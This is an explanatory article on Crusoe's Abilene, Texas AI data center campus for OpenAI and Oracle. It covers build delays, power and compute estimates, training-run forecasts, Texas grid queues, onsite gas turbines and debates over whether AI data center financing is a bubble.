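# Crusoe and the Abilene Data Center in Debates over AI Scaling, Energy and Investment

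## The Abilene campus and what forecasters infer from it about AI training

Crusoe is an American company that builds data centers for artificial intelligence. It started by running cryptocurrency computers on natural gas that oil producers would otherwise have burned off. Its best-known project is a campus of eight buildings in Abilene, Texas, with a stated capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly what Seattle draws on average. Crusoe builds and co-owns the campus. Oracle, the software and cloud company, leases it and owns the chips inside, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses those chips. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the $500 billion data center program that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced at the White House in January 2025.

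Most AI companies reveal little about what they build and when it starts operating. The Abilene campus is better documented, through permits, satellite pictures, company announcements and remarks to investors, so people who disagree about AI often cite it. Energy analysts cite it when discussing whether the grid can keep up, investors when discussing whether the building boom is a bubble, and officials when discussing how government can speed construction. Forecasters of AI progress use the number of chips on the site to estimate the largest model OpenAI could train there, and then use that model's size to estimate how fast AI will progress.

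### The building record

Construction began in June 2024. In March 2025, as work started on the last six buildings, Crusoe (2025) aimed to power the first two buildings in the first half of that year and complete all eight in mid-2026. On September 30, Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was live. It said that the first two buildings had power within a year of groundbreaking and that Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June.

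That more or less meets the first target, but supplying a building with electricity is easier than getting tens of thousands of chips working. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, notes that some companies call a data center "operational" when it first draws power, and others when its first computers are running. Its running log of the Abilene site, *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, dates the first building's full operation to late September 2025 and the second's to late December.

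The rest came more slowly than planned. Oracle had delivered 42% of the campus's capacity by June 2026, The Next Web reported. By September it had delivered 75%, or six buildings and 618 megawatts (MW), according to remarks quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. Epoch AI estimates November 1, 2026, reasoning that Building 8 looked in March about as Building 3 had the previous September, and that Building 3 then needed seven more months. But Epoch AI's own log shows that Building 3 wasn't running until late May, eight months later, which would move the estimate to late November. The evidence therefore supports only an approximate date of November.

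The campus therefore reached full operation some four or five months after Crusoe's mid-2026 target. The buildings were closer to schedule, since satellite pictures from late July show the last four structurally complete and roofed, with work continuing inside. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) forecast that Abilene would pass 1 GW in July 2026, but Epoch AI's later estimates put that around November. The delay is small for a project that took about 29 months, but it matters to anyone who uses a builder's press release to estimate when the next AI model will arrive.

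### What counts as a gigawatt

Descriptions of Abilene's size use two measures of power. IT power is what the computing equipment alone can use, while facility power covers the whole site, including cooling and electrical losses. Each building has 103 MW of IT power, so the eight buildings have 824 MW. Epoch AI puts facility power at 147 MW per building, or 1,176 MW for the campus, in line with Crusoe's figure of 1.2 GW. Abilene is therefore a gigawatt site only by facility power. Its facility power is about 1.4 times its IT power, a high ratio for a modern data center, partly because the site cools its water with air-blown chillers in a hot climate instead of evaporating it.

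Computing capacity is measured in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (the standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would match a site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates, with facility power calculated at 147 MW per building.

| Estimated date | Buildings running | IT power | Facility power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 147 MW | 127,000 |
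| Dec 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 294 MW | 255,000 |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 588 MW | 509,000 |
| Sept 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 882 MW | 764,000 |
| Nov 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW | 1,019,000 |

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute estimates these numbers. AI chips give off so much heat that their cooling equipment has to be outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. Analysts count the cooling units and the fans on each one (24 per unit at Abilene), then estimate cooling capacity using a statistical model fitted to hundreds of commercial cooling products. They divide that capacity by an overhead factor to get IT power, and multiply IT power by a second factor to get facility power. They then compare the result with building permits, air-quality permits and company disclosures. For Abilene, six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 MW per building, and the analysts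 settled on 147 MW. Across all sites, Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values about 80% of the time. The Abilene estimate should be more accurate than that, because Crusoe disclosed the number of chips and Oracle later confirmed the 103 MW figure.

Satellite images are good evidence of how much a site can hold but weaker evidence of when its chips began to work. In April 2026 Epoch AI listed four buildings, or 0.6 GW of facility power, as running. On April 22 Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational in Abilene, which is the IT power of two buildings, or about 0.3 GW for the facility. Epoch AI halved its figure the next day, according to the update note in its *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Buildings 3 and 4 had looked finished from above since late March, and one of the few outward signs that they were not yet fully running was that fewer cars were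 parked beside them than beside the first two. Even the revised date for those buildings, late May, may be slightly early, since four of eight buildings would be 50% of capacity and Oracle's figure in June was 42%.

### From a press release to a training run

A model learns from data during training, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. In March 2025, Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI computing on the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate from Crusoe's announcements how large a training run Abilene could support.

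The first obstacle was the unclear unit in Crusoe's claim that each building could operate up to "50,000 NVIDIA GB200 NVL72s". An NVL72 is a rack of 72 AI chips that draws over 100 kilowatts, so 50,000 racks would need more than 5 GW per building, which is absurd. A GB200, strictly speaking, is a module with two AI chips and one ordinary processor, and each AI chip contains two pieces of silicon, called dies. Crusoe's figure could therefore mean 100,000 AI chips per building if it counted modules, 50,000 if it counted chips, or 25,000 if it counted dies.

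Nesov used power figures to work out whether Crusoe was counting chips or dies. Crusoe gave a little over 200 MW for the first two buildings, and each chip, with its share of the surrounding equipment, uses 2.0 to 2.3 kilowatts by industry estimates. About 100 MW per building could therefore support 43,000 to 50,000 chips. Nesov concluded that Crusoe was counting chips and that an earlier statement of 100,000 "GPUs" per building must have counted dies. Epoch AI reads the phrase the same way. Oracle's later numbers are also consistent with this reading. It delivered 131,000 GPUs to Abilene in the quarter when the delivered share of the campus rose from 42% to 75%. If a third of the campus holds 131,000, the whole campus holds about 400,000, or 50,000 per building.

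The rest is multiplication. One of these chips can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit number format long standard in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so Nesov assumed that a run gets 40% of that peak. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds. For the two buildings of the first phase:

100,000 chips × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP

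Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster and less precise, would double the total. For comparison, Nesov puts GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, at about 2 × 10²⁵. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts xAI's Grok 4, the largest known training run of 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

The full campus, with four times as many chips, would give 3.2 × 10²⁷. Nesov's estimates are higher. *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) gives about 4 × 10²⁷, from 400,000 to 500,000 chips running for three and a half months. Elsewhere Nesov gives 5 × 10²⁷, from 500,000 chips, assuming that a company with no bigger system coming soon would let each run go on for longer. The chip counts differ partly because there are two measures of power. Nesov noticed that eight buildings at 100 to 115 MW came to much less than Crusoe's 1.2 GW, and allowed for more chips to close the gap. Oracle has since confirmed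 103 MW of IT power per building, so cooling and losses account for the difference and the lower count looks right. With 400,000 chips running for three and a half months, the total is about 3.7 × 10²⁷, some 180 times GPT-4's.

### How much of Abilene goes into one run

This is the largest run the campus could host if OpenAI did nothing else there for a whole season. That seems physically possible, because Crusoe designed the eight buildings to link hundreds of thousands of chips on a single network, so that they can train one model together rather than operate as separate computer halls. But OpenAI may not use the campus that way. Crusoe's September 2025 announcement mentions early training alongside inference, the running of finished models for users. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* cautions that operators can divide a site among many workloads.

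Forecasters also can't tell from OpenAI's other data centers whether Abilene is for training. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* reports that the company had 1.9 GW of data center capacity in 2025 and forecast internally that it would have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. OpenAI could keep Abilene for training and serve its users from elsewhere, or do the reverse. Nesov thinks most of what OpenAI is building is for inference and smaller experiments.

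*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the widely read AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates that a leading AI company uses about 40% of its computing for training runs and the rest for generating data, running experiments and serving customers. If OpenAI divided Abilene in that proportion, three and a half months would yield roughly 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP for training runs, which is three times the training compute of Grok 4 but well below the headline number.

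Dean's forecast is also a useful check on timing because it was made independently of Abilene. Dean does not mention the campus, Crusoe or Stargate, only that Oracle rents computing to OpenAI. Starting from world chip production and a leading company's likely share of it, Dean projected in April 2025 that a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would be finished by February 2026 and one of 2 × 10²⁸ by March 2027. Abilene alone could not have met those dates. The two buildings running in February 2026 would have needed about 15 months for the first run, and the full campus would need about 19 months for the second. OpenAI has other sites, so this does not refute Dean, but reconciling the two forecasts requires assuming larger or additional training systems elsewhere, or several sites working on one model.

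### Whether training needs one site at all

In principle, several sites can train one model together. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a hypothetical 10 GW training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber. Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of each batch of data. The sites then exchange their proposed corrections to the model, average them and go on to the next batch. A batch takes about five seconds, so the exchange has to be much faster than that. Light crosses the ring in 24 milliseconds, and with enough fiber the whole exchange takes less than a quarter of a second. In the worst case, a 100-day run takes five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, under 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

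The example is only a calculation, and companies have done less in practice. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia trained a mid-sized model across two sites 1,000 kilometers apart. Long links add points of failure and require permits in many jurisdictions and more engineering work, and Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get them. In November 2025, its best guess was that training on one site would remain the norm for two years, though it called this far from clear.

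Nesov's number is too high if OpenAI divides the campus among many uses, but too low if it links the campus with others. In the second case, forecasters can't infer from any single site how large a model the company can train. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices on tasks and learns from the results, has less need for a single site because much of the computing consists of separate attempts that can run almost anywhere. Dean expected the work done after pretraining, the first long pass over text, to take 60% of training computing in 2026.

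That shift also affects whether a bigger run means a better model. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov worries that text is running out. With a design that activates only a small part of the model for each word, a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would make best use of about 400 trillion tokens, or word fragments. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed at the time held 36 to 40 trillion, so training on them five times would supply only about half that amount. Reinforcement learning and machine-written training data ease this limit, but they also make the size of a site a weaker guide to the quality of the models trained there. Nesov also expected models trained on the computing of 2026 to reach users partly in 2027 and 2028, so forecasters could infer little about the models of November 2026 from a full campus that month.

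### Whether the growth continues

Forecasters use Abilene mainly as a data point in the growth of AI training systems. Nesov's trend has three points: 24,000 chips and 22 MW for the largest training system of 2022, 100,000 chips and 150 MW in 2024, and Abilene's 400,000 chips and 900 MW in 2026. Every two years, computing grew about twelvefold and power about sixfold. If that trend continued, the largest system of 2028 would use about 5 GW. In the autumn of 2025, Nesov predicted that the largest training systems of 2027 and 2028 would instead be nearer 2 GW. OpenAI had announced about 7 GW of sites over three years, but they were scattered, and a company planning one enormous training run would want larger single sites to keep that option open.

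Nesov put the cost of Abilene's computing at $22 billion to $28 billion, a little under the $31.2 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the whole site. The cost of the leading system had been rising by a factor of 2.35 a year. At that pace, the leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov thought borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which would take an enormous commercial success to finance. Once spending stops rising, growth in computing power falls from about 3.5 times a year to the 1.4 times that comes from cheaper computing.

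In June 2026, Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. In September it found a doubling time of ten months for power, a result listed in its *AI data centers*. Over two years, these rates amount to about elevenfold growth in computing and a little over fivefold growth in power, so Epoch AI and Nesov nearly agree about past growth. The trend rests on few data points, and when Epoch AI varied its inputs within their likely error, annual growth in computing ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times, with a central estimate of 3.3.

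Construction plans for the next two years support Nesov's prediction on power. The largest site that Epoch AI tracks for 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power, or around 2.7 GW for the whole facility on Epoch AI's usual ratio for such companies. Growth at the recent rate would require about 3.6 GW of IT power by then. Growth in computing should slow less, because each new generation of chips does more computing per watt. In June Epoch AI projected that no site would meaningfully surpass Colossus 2, the Tennessee data center of Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, until the second half of 2027, and that the record would then jump to 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Epoch AI treats this as a pause before a return to trend. These projections don't quite test Nesov's prediction, because they cover individual sites and his prediction was about training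 systems. Two linked campuses could exceed it without any record-breaking site, and a 2.7 GW site that mostly serves customers would not count against it.

Abilene is no longer the leading AI data center. By November 2026 it ranked third in IT power on Epoch AI's list, behind the New Carlisle site in Indiana that Amazon runs for Anthropic (1,037 MW) and Colossus 2 (946 MW), which also ranked first in computing capacity. In September 2025 Oracle (2025) had described Abilene as on track to be "the world's largest supercluster when fully built". Oracle may have meant the largest set of chips on one network, which is a narrower claim than the largest site and harder for outsiders to check. Abilene has one million H100-equivalents. In November 2025 Epoch AI calculated that the largest training run two years later would need about 2.5 million if training runs kept growing at their usual pace.

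## Whether electricity supply limits AI, with Abilene as the test case

At the recent pace of growth, the largest AI data center of 2028 would need more than four times Abilene's power, and many people doubt that the American electricity system can support sites that big. Their doubts combine three separate claims: that the country has too few power plants, that its grids can't connect new users fast enough, and that the power costs too much. These problems need different remedies. For example, a data center waiting for a transmission line would be helped by faster approvals, but not by more power plants.

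### Too few plants, too few connections or too high a price

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, calls electricity supply the "most acutely binding constraint" on American computing. Total US generating capacity grew by 172 GW after 2010, to 1,318 GW, but grid operators plan around the capacity they can rely on when demand peaks. PJM, which runs the largest US grid, counts as reliable 95% of a nuclear plant's capacity, 84% of a coal plant's, 78% of a gas plant's, 34% of an onshore wind farm's and 13% of a solar farm's. Wind and solar have been replacing coal, so by this measure capacity has stagnated or fallen. CSIS concludes that the US has effectively no spare capacity, and that each new gigawatt of data centers needs a new gigawatt of reliable supply in the same region. Anthropic made a similar argument in July 2025, estimating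 that American AI would need at least 50 GW by 2028 and saying that the energy system wasn't equipped for such growth.

CSIS applied PJM's percentages to the whole country, which it admits is rough, and those percentages are a poor fit for Texas in summer. Demand on the ERCOT grid, which serves most of Texas, reached a record 91.1 GW on July 22, 2026, according to EIA's *Hourly peak load in ERCOT set a new record* (2026). Solar farms supplied nearly 29 GW in the peak hour, S&P Global reported. Batteries were charging then because there was power to spare, and wholesale prices stayed below $30 per megawatt-hour. Demand is harder to meet on a winter night, and ERCOT forecasts a shortage in the summer of 2028, though that depends on how many data centers are added by then.

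*Why American data centers can't plug in* (Works in Progress, 2026) includes the same forecast, but argues that America has enough electricity for its data centers and can't get it to them. It opens with Abilene. Grids are built for a few hours of extreme demand, and in 2024, 42% of ERCOT's capacity went unused half the time. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) cites a Duke University study which found that grids could take on roughly 100 GW of new demand without new plants or lines if the new users cut back in the hours of greatest strain.

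The two claims are hard to separate because power plants also have to queue for a connection. In 2025 PJM could not buy enough future capacity to cover its projected demand, and the price of what it did buy rose from $2.2 billion to $14.7 billion. Many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in its queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that connecting 30% of them would have made the auction 63% cheaper.

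Hardly anyone argues that price alone limits AI. CSIS says that developers care far more about how soon they get power than about what it costs. Price comes up mainly as an objection to generating power at the data center. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* (June 2026) says on-site generation has made Stargate both slower and more expensive. In a December 2025 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, Anson Ho and three colleagues argued that power is less of a bottleneck than people think.

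### How a queue delays a data center

A developer begins by asking the utility and the grid operator for a connection. Engineers simulate the grid at peak demand with the new site added, look for lines and transformers that would overload, and estimate the cost of upgrading them. The developer then decides whether to go on. If so, engineers do a further study to work out the physical connection and its cost. If the developer accepts that cost too, the parties sign an agreement and the utility starts building. Power plants go through much the same steps, and for those with agreements signed in 2023, the median time from request to agreement was 34 months.

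Much of the delay arises because each study depends on the ones before it. Suppose one data center needs a new transmission line. Engineers include that line in their model when they study the next site. If the first developer then pulls out, nobody builds the line, and the engineers may have to study the second site again. Developers have withdrawn 72% of the requests they made since 2000, so this happens often. In one extreme case, a restudy raised a wind farm's upgrade bill from $33.5 million to $99 million after the farm had started running.

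Long waits also encourage developers to file speculative requests in several places at once, which lengthens the waits further. Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2025), in *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, give the example of the utility AEP Ohio, which had requests for 35 GW in mid-2024. The developers behind 68% of those requests did not control the land they meant to build on.

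Texas designed its grid connection process for a queue of 40 to 50 large projects but received 225 new requests in 2025, according to ABC13's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy*. ERCOT's *Interconnection and Grid Analysis Update* (2026) shows another 198 requests in the first three months of 2026. In October 2025, Works in Progress counted 143.5 GW of data centers waiting to connect, compared with record demand of 85.9 GW (85.5 GW by ERCOT's own figure). Vegas (2026) told Texas senators in *ERCOT Update* that the queue held about 474 GW of large users by June 2026. Data centers made up about 90% of that, or some 427 GW, which was triple the October figure and nearly five times the new demand record.

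ERCOT (2026) has stopped studying these projects one at a time and will study a first group, called Batch Zero, together. In spring 2027 it will tell each project how much power it can have from 2028 to 2032, and that fall it will publish a plan for new transmission lines. A project without the required studies by July 10, 2026 has to wait for the next batch, which opens for applications in summer 2027. Batch Zero started late because in August the governor ordered an audit of data center projects. Baker Botts' *ERCOT Batch Zero* (2026) reports that ERCOT issued provisional classifications on September 3, nearly four weeks behind schedule. ERCOT hoped to finish the audit by December, according to Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026).

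Developers can get through the grid connection process faster if they generate some of their own power or let ERCOT cut their supply when local lines are overloaded. ERCOT says a site with no grid connection generally avoids the process.

### How much of the demand is real

The energy-efficiency advocate Amory Lovins and Jonathan Koomey, who studies the energy use of computing, have both warned against building power plants for data centers that may never exist. The Texas queue supports that warning. Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test* gives a breakdown from April 2026:

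| Stage of the request | Capacity |
|---|---|
| No studies submitted | 321 GW |
| Under ERCOT review | 93.7 GW |
| Met the planning requirements | 22 GW |
| Approved to switch on, not yet operating | 3.2 GW |
| Operating | 5.9 GW |

Nearly three-quarters of the capacity had no engineering study, and little more than 1% was running. Batch Zero removed much of the speculative capacity, but in July about 205 GW still appeared eligible, or about 170 times the capacity of the Abilene campus.

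Forecasts for Texas differ widely depending on how many of these requests the forecaster believes. ERCOT's preliminary forecast in April 2026 put peak demand at 368 GW in 2032, with over 250 GW coming from large projects. Ascend Analytics forecasts 120 GW in 2030 in *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* (2026), which also cites another ERCOT forecast of 154 GW by 2035. Nationally, CSIS expects that 80 GW or more of data centers could open by 2030 and use over 800 terawatt-hours a year, but 80 GW running every hour of the year would use only about 700. The CSIS figure works if the 80 GW covers only IT power, with cooling on top, and the chips run almost constantly.

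Even if most of the projects in the Texas queue are never built, the rest could still strain the grid. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of power capacity at the end of 2025. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, projected about 100 GW by 2030. Reaching that would take growth of roughly 27% a year, far slower than the growth of the Texas queue.

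### How Abilene gets its power

Accounts conflict on whether Abilene runs mainly on the grid or on gas. Crusoe has said that the site's connection to the Texas grid lets it "primarily draw" on the region's renewable energy, as quoted in Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene*. Pandey and colleagues also listed Abilene among the sites that run on the grid in December 2025. But Crusoe has built a 360 MW gas plant beside the data halls. Lockwood, who keeps notes on large computing sites, says the permit application describes the plant as backup. Cleanview suggests that gas may have been the main supply at first and would become backup once the full grid connection was ready. At the opening ceremony in September 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that they were burning gas to run the data center.

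Abilene has a 200 MW substation, dating from 2022 and expanded in 2024, and a newer 1 GW one. The table compares the equipment Epoch AI saw in satellite pictures with the maximum power the running buildings could draw, at 147 MW each.

| Date | Grid substations | Onsite gas | Peak need of running buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late September 2025 | 200 MW | 5 of 10 turbines, about 180 MW | 147 MW |
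| March 2026 | 200 MW, with 1 GW more nearly complete | 360 MW | 294 MW |
| Late July 2026 | 1.2 GW | 360 MW | 588 MW |
| November 2026 | 1.2 GW | 360 MW | 1,176 MW |

The old substation could run the first building on its own, but not the first two at full load, when they can draw 294 MW. Epoch AI says it could run both, which is true only at lower loads. Last winter, the site therefore needed its turbines whenever both buildings were under heavy load. The six buildings running by September 2026 could draw 882 MW. The gas plant could supply at most 360 MW of that, leaving 522 MW for the grid, far more than the old substation can carry. Unless those buildings were mostly idle, the new substation was in use by then. With all eight buildings at full load, gas can supply no more than 31% of the power.

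The conflicting accounts mostly describe different stages of the project. Gas helped power the first buildings, and the finished campus has to rely mainly on the grid. Satellite pictures can't show how many hours the turbines run now. Every user of the Texas grid draws on the same mix of wind, solar, gas, coal and nuclear plants, so the campus's grid supply isn't purely wind power, whatever contracts Crusoe has signed.

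If Abilene had to run on gas permanently, it would support the claim that grids can't connect large users in time, and would also show that a rich enough customer can do without them. A campus that runs mainly on the grid is evidence against that claim. Texas completed a gigawatt substation about 25 months after construction began, and the state had enough power to supply it in summer 2026. But Abilene joined the queue early and had a substation before Crusoe broke ground. Pandey and colleagues note that the large data centers opening in 2024 and 2025 had secured their power in 2022 and 2023, before the rush. A developer who applies in Texas today faces a much longer queue.

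Two other Stargate sites depend more heavily on gas than Abilene does. In April 2026 Epoch AI listed onsite gas as the only power source for the 2 GW site in Shackelford County, Texas, and the 2.2 GW site in New Mexico. The Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio sites were to use the grid.

### What developers pay for speed

Pandey and colleagues estimate that an AI data center can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt. On that figure, opening a 400 MW site six months late costs:

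0.4 GW × 0.5 years × $10–12 billion = $2.0–2.4 billion in revenue

Suppose that onsite power costs $50 per megawatt-hour more than grid power. For a full gigawatt running all year, the extra cost is:

1,000 MW × 8,760 hours × $50 = $438 million a year

The extra cost for the 400 MW site is $175 million a year. Six months of revenue would cover that for more than eleven years, which explains why developers will pay so much to avoid a queue.

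The calculation overstates the benefit of onsite gas because it counts revenue rather than profit. If a fifth of the revenue were profit, six months of early power would be worth $400 million to $480 million, or two to three years of the extra cost. That is still a reasonable trade for a site that expects a grid connection soon, but a poor one for a site that will burn gas for a decade. The $50 figure also assumes that the owner can spread the cost of the turbines over several years of use, and early power has no value if the building or the chips aren't ready.

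By March 2026 the old substation and the gas plant at Abilene could together supply about 560 MW, but only two buildings were running, and the next two didn't start until late May. A shortage of generating equipment therefore probably doesn't explain the wait, though faulty equipment might. Cleanview, citing reporting by The Information, says the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Meanwhile, Amazon's grid-powered site in New Carlisle, where work began at about the same time as at Abilene, passed 1 GW in March.

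Cleanview also blames the gas plants for Stargate's cost. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, has said the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants. A typical data center building without chips costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. But at the prices Pandey and colleagues give, a gigawatt of the turbines Crusoe uses costs only $1.7 billion to $2.0 billion, so the turbines account for about a fifth of the difference.

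### The limits of onsite gas

Crusoe ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, nearly 1 GW in all. These are aeroderivative turbines, which are adapted from jet engines, take up little space and can reach full power in ten minutes. Cleanview suggests that most or all of them could be meant for Abilene, since together with 180 MW of turbines from Caterpillar's Solar Turbines they would match the campus's 1.2 GW. So far the evidence is against this, since a thermal drone survey by SynMax, a data company, found ten generating units there, only five of them from GE Vernova. Crusoe has also signed a contract for 1.2 GW of turbines with Boom Supersonic, which is developing a supersonic airliner and wants to use the profits to help pay for it. Altogether these orders come to about 2.4 GW, twice what the Abilene campus can draw.

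SemiAnalysis expects the market for onsite gas to more than double each year, and counted twelve suppliers with US data center orders of over 400 MW each. But developers who use onsite gas to avoid waiting for a grid connection now have to wait for turbines. Crews can install an aeroderivative turbine in two to four weeks, but new orders take 18 to 36 months to arrive. Piston engines take 15 to 24 months, and the large combined-cycle plants that use fuel most efficiently can take up to seven years. Turbine makers can't easily speed up, because the blades require single-crystal nickel alloys and scarce metals, including yttrium, whose export China controls. Crusoe ordered early enough to finish its plant 13 months after work on it began. A developer ordering at the end of 2026 might not receive turbines until 2028 or 2029, by which time some Batch Zero projects should have grid power.

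A site that relies on its own turbines has to buy spares to match the grid's reliability, which adds to the cost. The American grid delivers power 99.93% of the time, or all but about six hours a year.

Pandey and colleagues report that developers also need an air permit, which can take a year or more even in Texas. Cleanview reports that Texas approved the Abilene plant in six days, although its two accounts disagree on whether the application was made in August 2024 or January 2025. Opponents have repeatedly blocked a permit for a 400 MW plant at a data center in New Jersey, and New Mexico's land office blocked a gas pipeline to the Stargate site in that state.

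The pollution depends on how long the turbines run. A simple turbine of this type emits roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so the 360 MW plant at Abilene would emit about 1.6 million tonnes a year if it ran continuously. If it ran only as backup, for 100 hours a year, it would emit about 18,000 tonnes. Emissions of nitrogen oxides also depend on running time. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog, and they affect people living nearby most.

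## Whether Crusoe's projects are signs of an investment bubble

Developers pay extra for early power because they expect each gigawatt of AI computing to earn billions of dollars a year. If customers can't keep paying that much, many data centers will be worth less than they cost. Critics who expect this call the building boom a bubble. Crusoe's projects have the features that worry these critics. The builder is young, the projects use a great deal of borrowed money, and Abilene's final customer, OpenAI, still loses money.

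### What would count as a bubble

In a bubble, investment exceeds what later revenue can repay by so much that asset prices and construction eventually fall sharply. The claim that Crusoe's projects are signs of a bubble would be false if AI customers pay for the leases of 2025 and 2026 out of income rather than new borrowing, lenders are repaid, and empty buildings find new tenants at similar rents. Oracle's lease at Abilene lasts 15 years, so a full test would take until about 2040. Signs of a bubble, such as falling rents, defaults and half-finished sites that nobody wants, would probably appear much sooner.

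Delays, cancelled sites and company failures are evidence of a bubble only if they happen because no customer would pay enough for the computing. They also happen in healthy industries. A customer may drop a site because it has found a better one, and a builder may fail because its rivals are cheaper. Crusoe finished the Abilene campus four or five months late, but the delay doesn't show whether the computing is worth its price.

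### Who loses if OpenAI can't pay

*Crusoe*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, describes a $15 billion joint venture that Crusoe, the investment firm Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure formed to build the campus. JPMorgan provided $9.6 billion of debt, which seems to include a $7.1 billion construction loan for the last six buildings. Crusoe and Blue Owl put in about $5 billion of equity. SiliconANGLE (2025) put the cost of the campus at $12 billion, so the building cost is uncertain by a few billion dollars.

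OpenAI's payments go to Oracle. Parameter's *OpenAI Partner Crusoe Raises $1.4B for AI Data Center Expansion* cites reports that OpenAI will pay $30 billion a year for up to 4.5 GW, part of it at Abilene. If every gigawatt costs the same, Abilene's share is:

1.2 GW ÷ 4.5 GW × $30 billion = $8 billion a year

Oracle owes rent under its own lease, whether or not OpenAI pays. Losses would therefore spread in stages:

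| Who | At stake | When they lose |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Chips and other equipment worth perhaps $16 billion, plus the remaining rent | OpenAI stops paying and no one else will pay as much |
| Crusoe and Blue Owl | About $5 billion of equity | Oracle stops paying rent and a new tenant pays less |
| JPMorgan and other lenders | $9.6 billion of loans | Oracle stops paying and the site has lost more than about a third of its value |

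The $16 billion is what remains of Epoch AI's $31.2 billion estimate for the whole site after subtracting the joint venture's $15 billion.

The landlords and banks thus depend mainly on Oracle, and investors have become nervous about it. Peck (2026) reported in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight* that Oracle's bonds due in 2055 were trading at 77 cents on the dollar in September 2026. Part of that discount is unrelated to AI, because long bonds lose value when interest rates rise, and the ten-year US Treasury yield had passed 5.3% by early October.

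The price of insuring Oracle's debt against default is a better measure. It reached about 203 basis points in the summer, or $2.03 million a year to insure $100 million of debt, the highest since 2008, according to Huxiu's *消失”的万亿债务* (2026). If creditors recovered 40% of their money after a default, that price would imply a 3.4% chance of default each year, or about 16% over five years. The true chance is probably lower, since insurers also charge for bearing the risk. Finance professionals whom Huxiu cites consider the rise a normal response to Oracle's new business model.

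### Revenue, debt and shared customers

The argument for a bubble has four premises: spending is running ahead of revenue, debt and a few interdependent customers hide the risk, chips lose value before loans are repaid, and developers won't build much of what they announce.

Crusoe's finances support the view that its projects are signs of a bubble. Sacra estimates Crusoe's 2024 revenue at $276 million and reports that the company projected about $500 million for 2025. Investors valued it at over $10 billion in October 2025, according to Crusoe (2025), and at $30.9 billion in September 2026, when it raised $3.9 billion. The later valuation is about 60 times the revenue projected for 2025. Investors are paying mainly for future contracts, which Crusoe values at more than $140 billion in total, according to *Crusoe raises $3.9bn and starts trucking data centres to spare power* (Dina, 2026).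 Those contracts are worth that much only if the customers can pay for years.

Even the richest customers have less spare cash than before. Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle together bought back $48 billion of their own shares in the last quarter of 2021, but only $4.6 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Huxiu interprets the fall as a sign that the money is going into construction instead. The five have also signed $831 billion of leases that don't yet appear on their balance sheets. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, calls such practices "shadow borrowing". Private lenders such as Blue Owl, backed by insurers and pension funds, supply much of the money.

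In *Credit Crunch*, Zitron (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic will need at least $50 billion of new debt every year and probably won't be able to raise it. Zitron cites as a warning sign $18 billion of Oracle-related data center debt trading at 84 cents on the dollar, a paper loss of $2.9 billion. The $18 billion matches the loans for the Stargate site in New Mexico, which Crusoe isn't building. In September, Oracle warned that site's developer that it might delay lease payments because of events outside its control. Peck reports that borrowing costs then rose briefly for other projects with Oracle as tenant.

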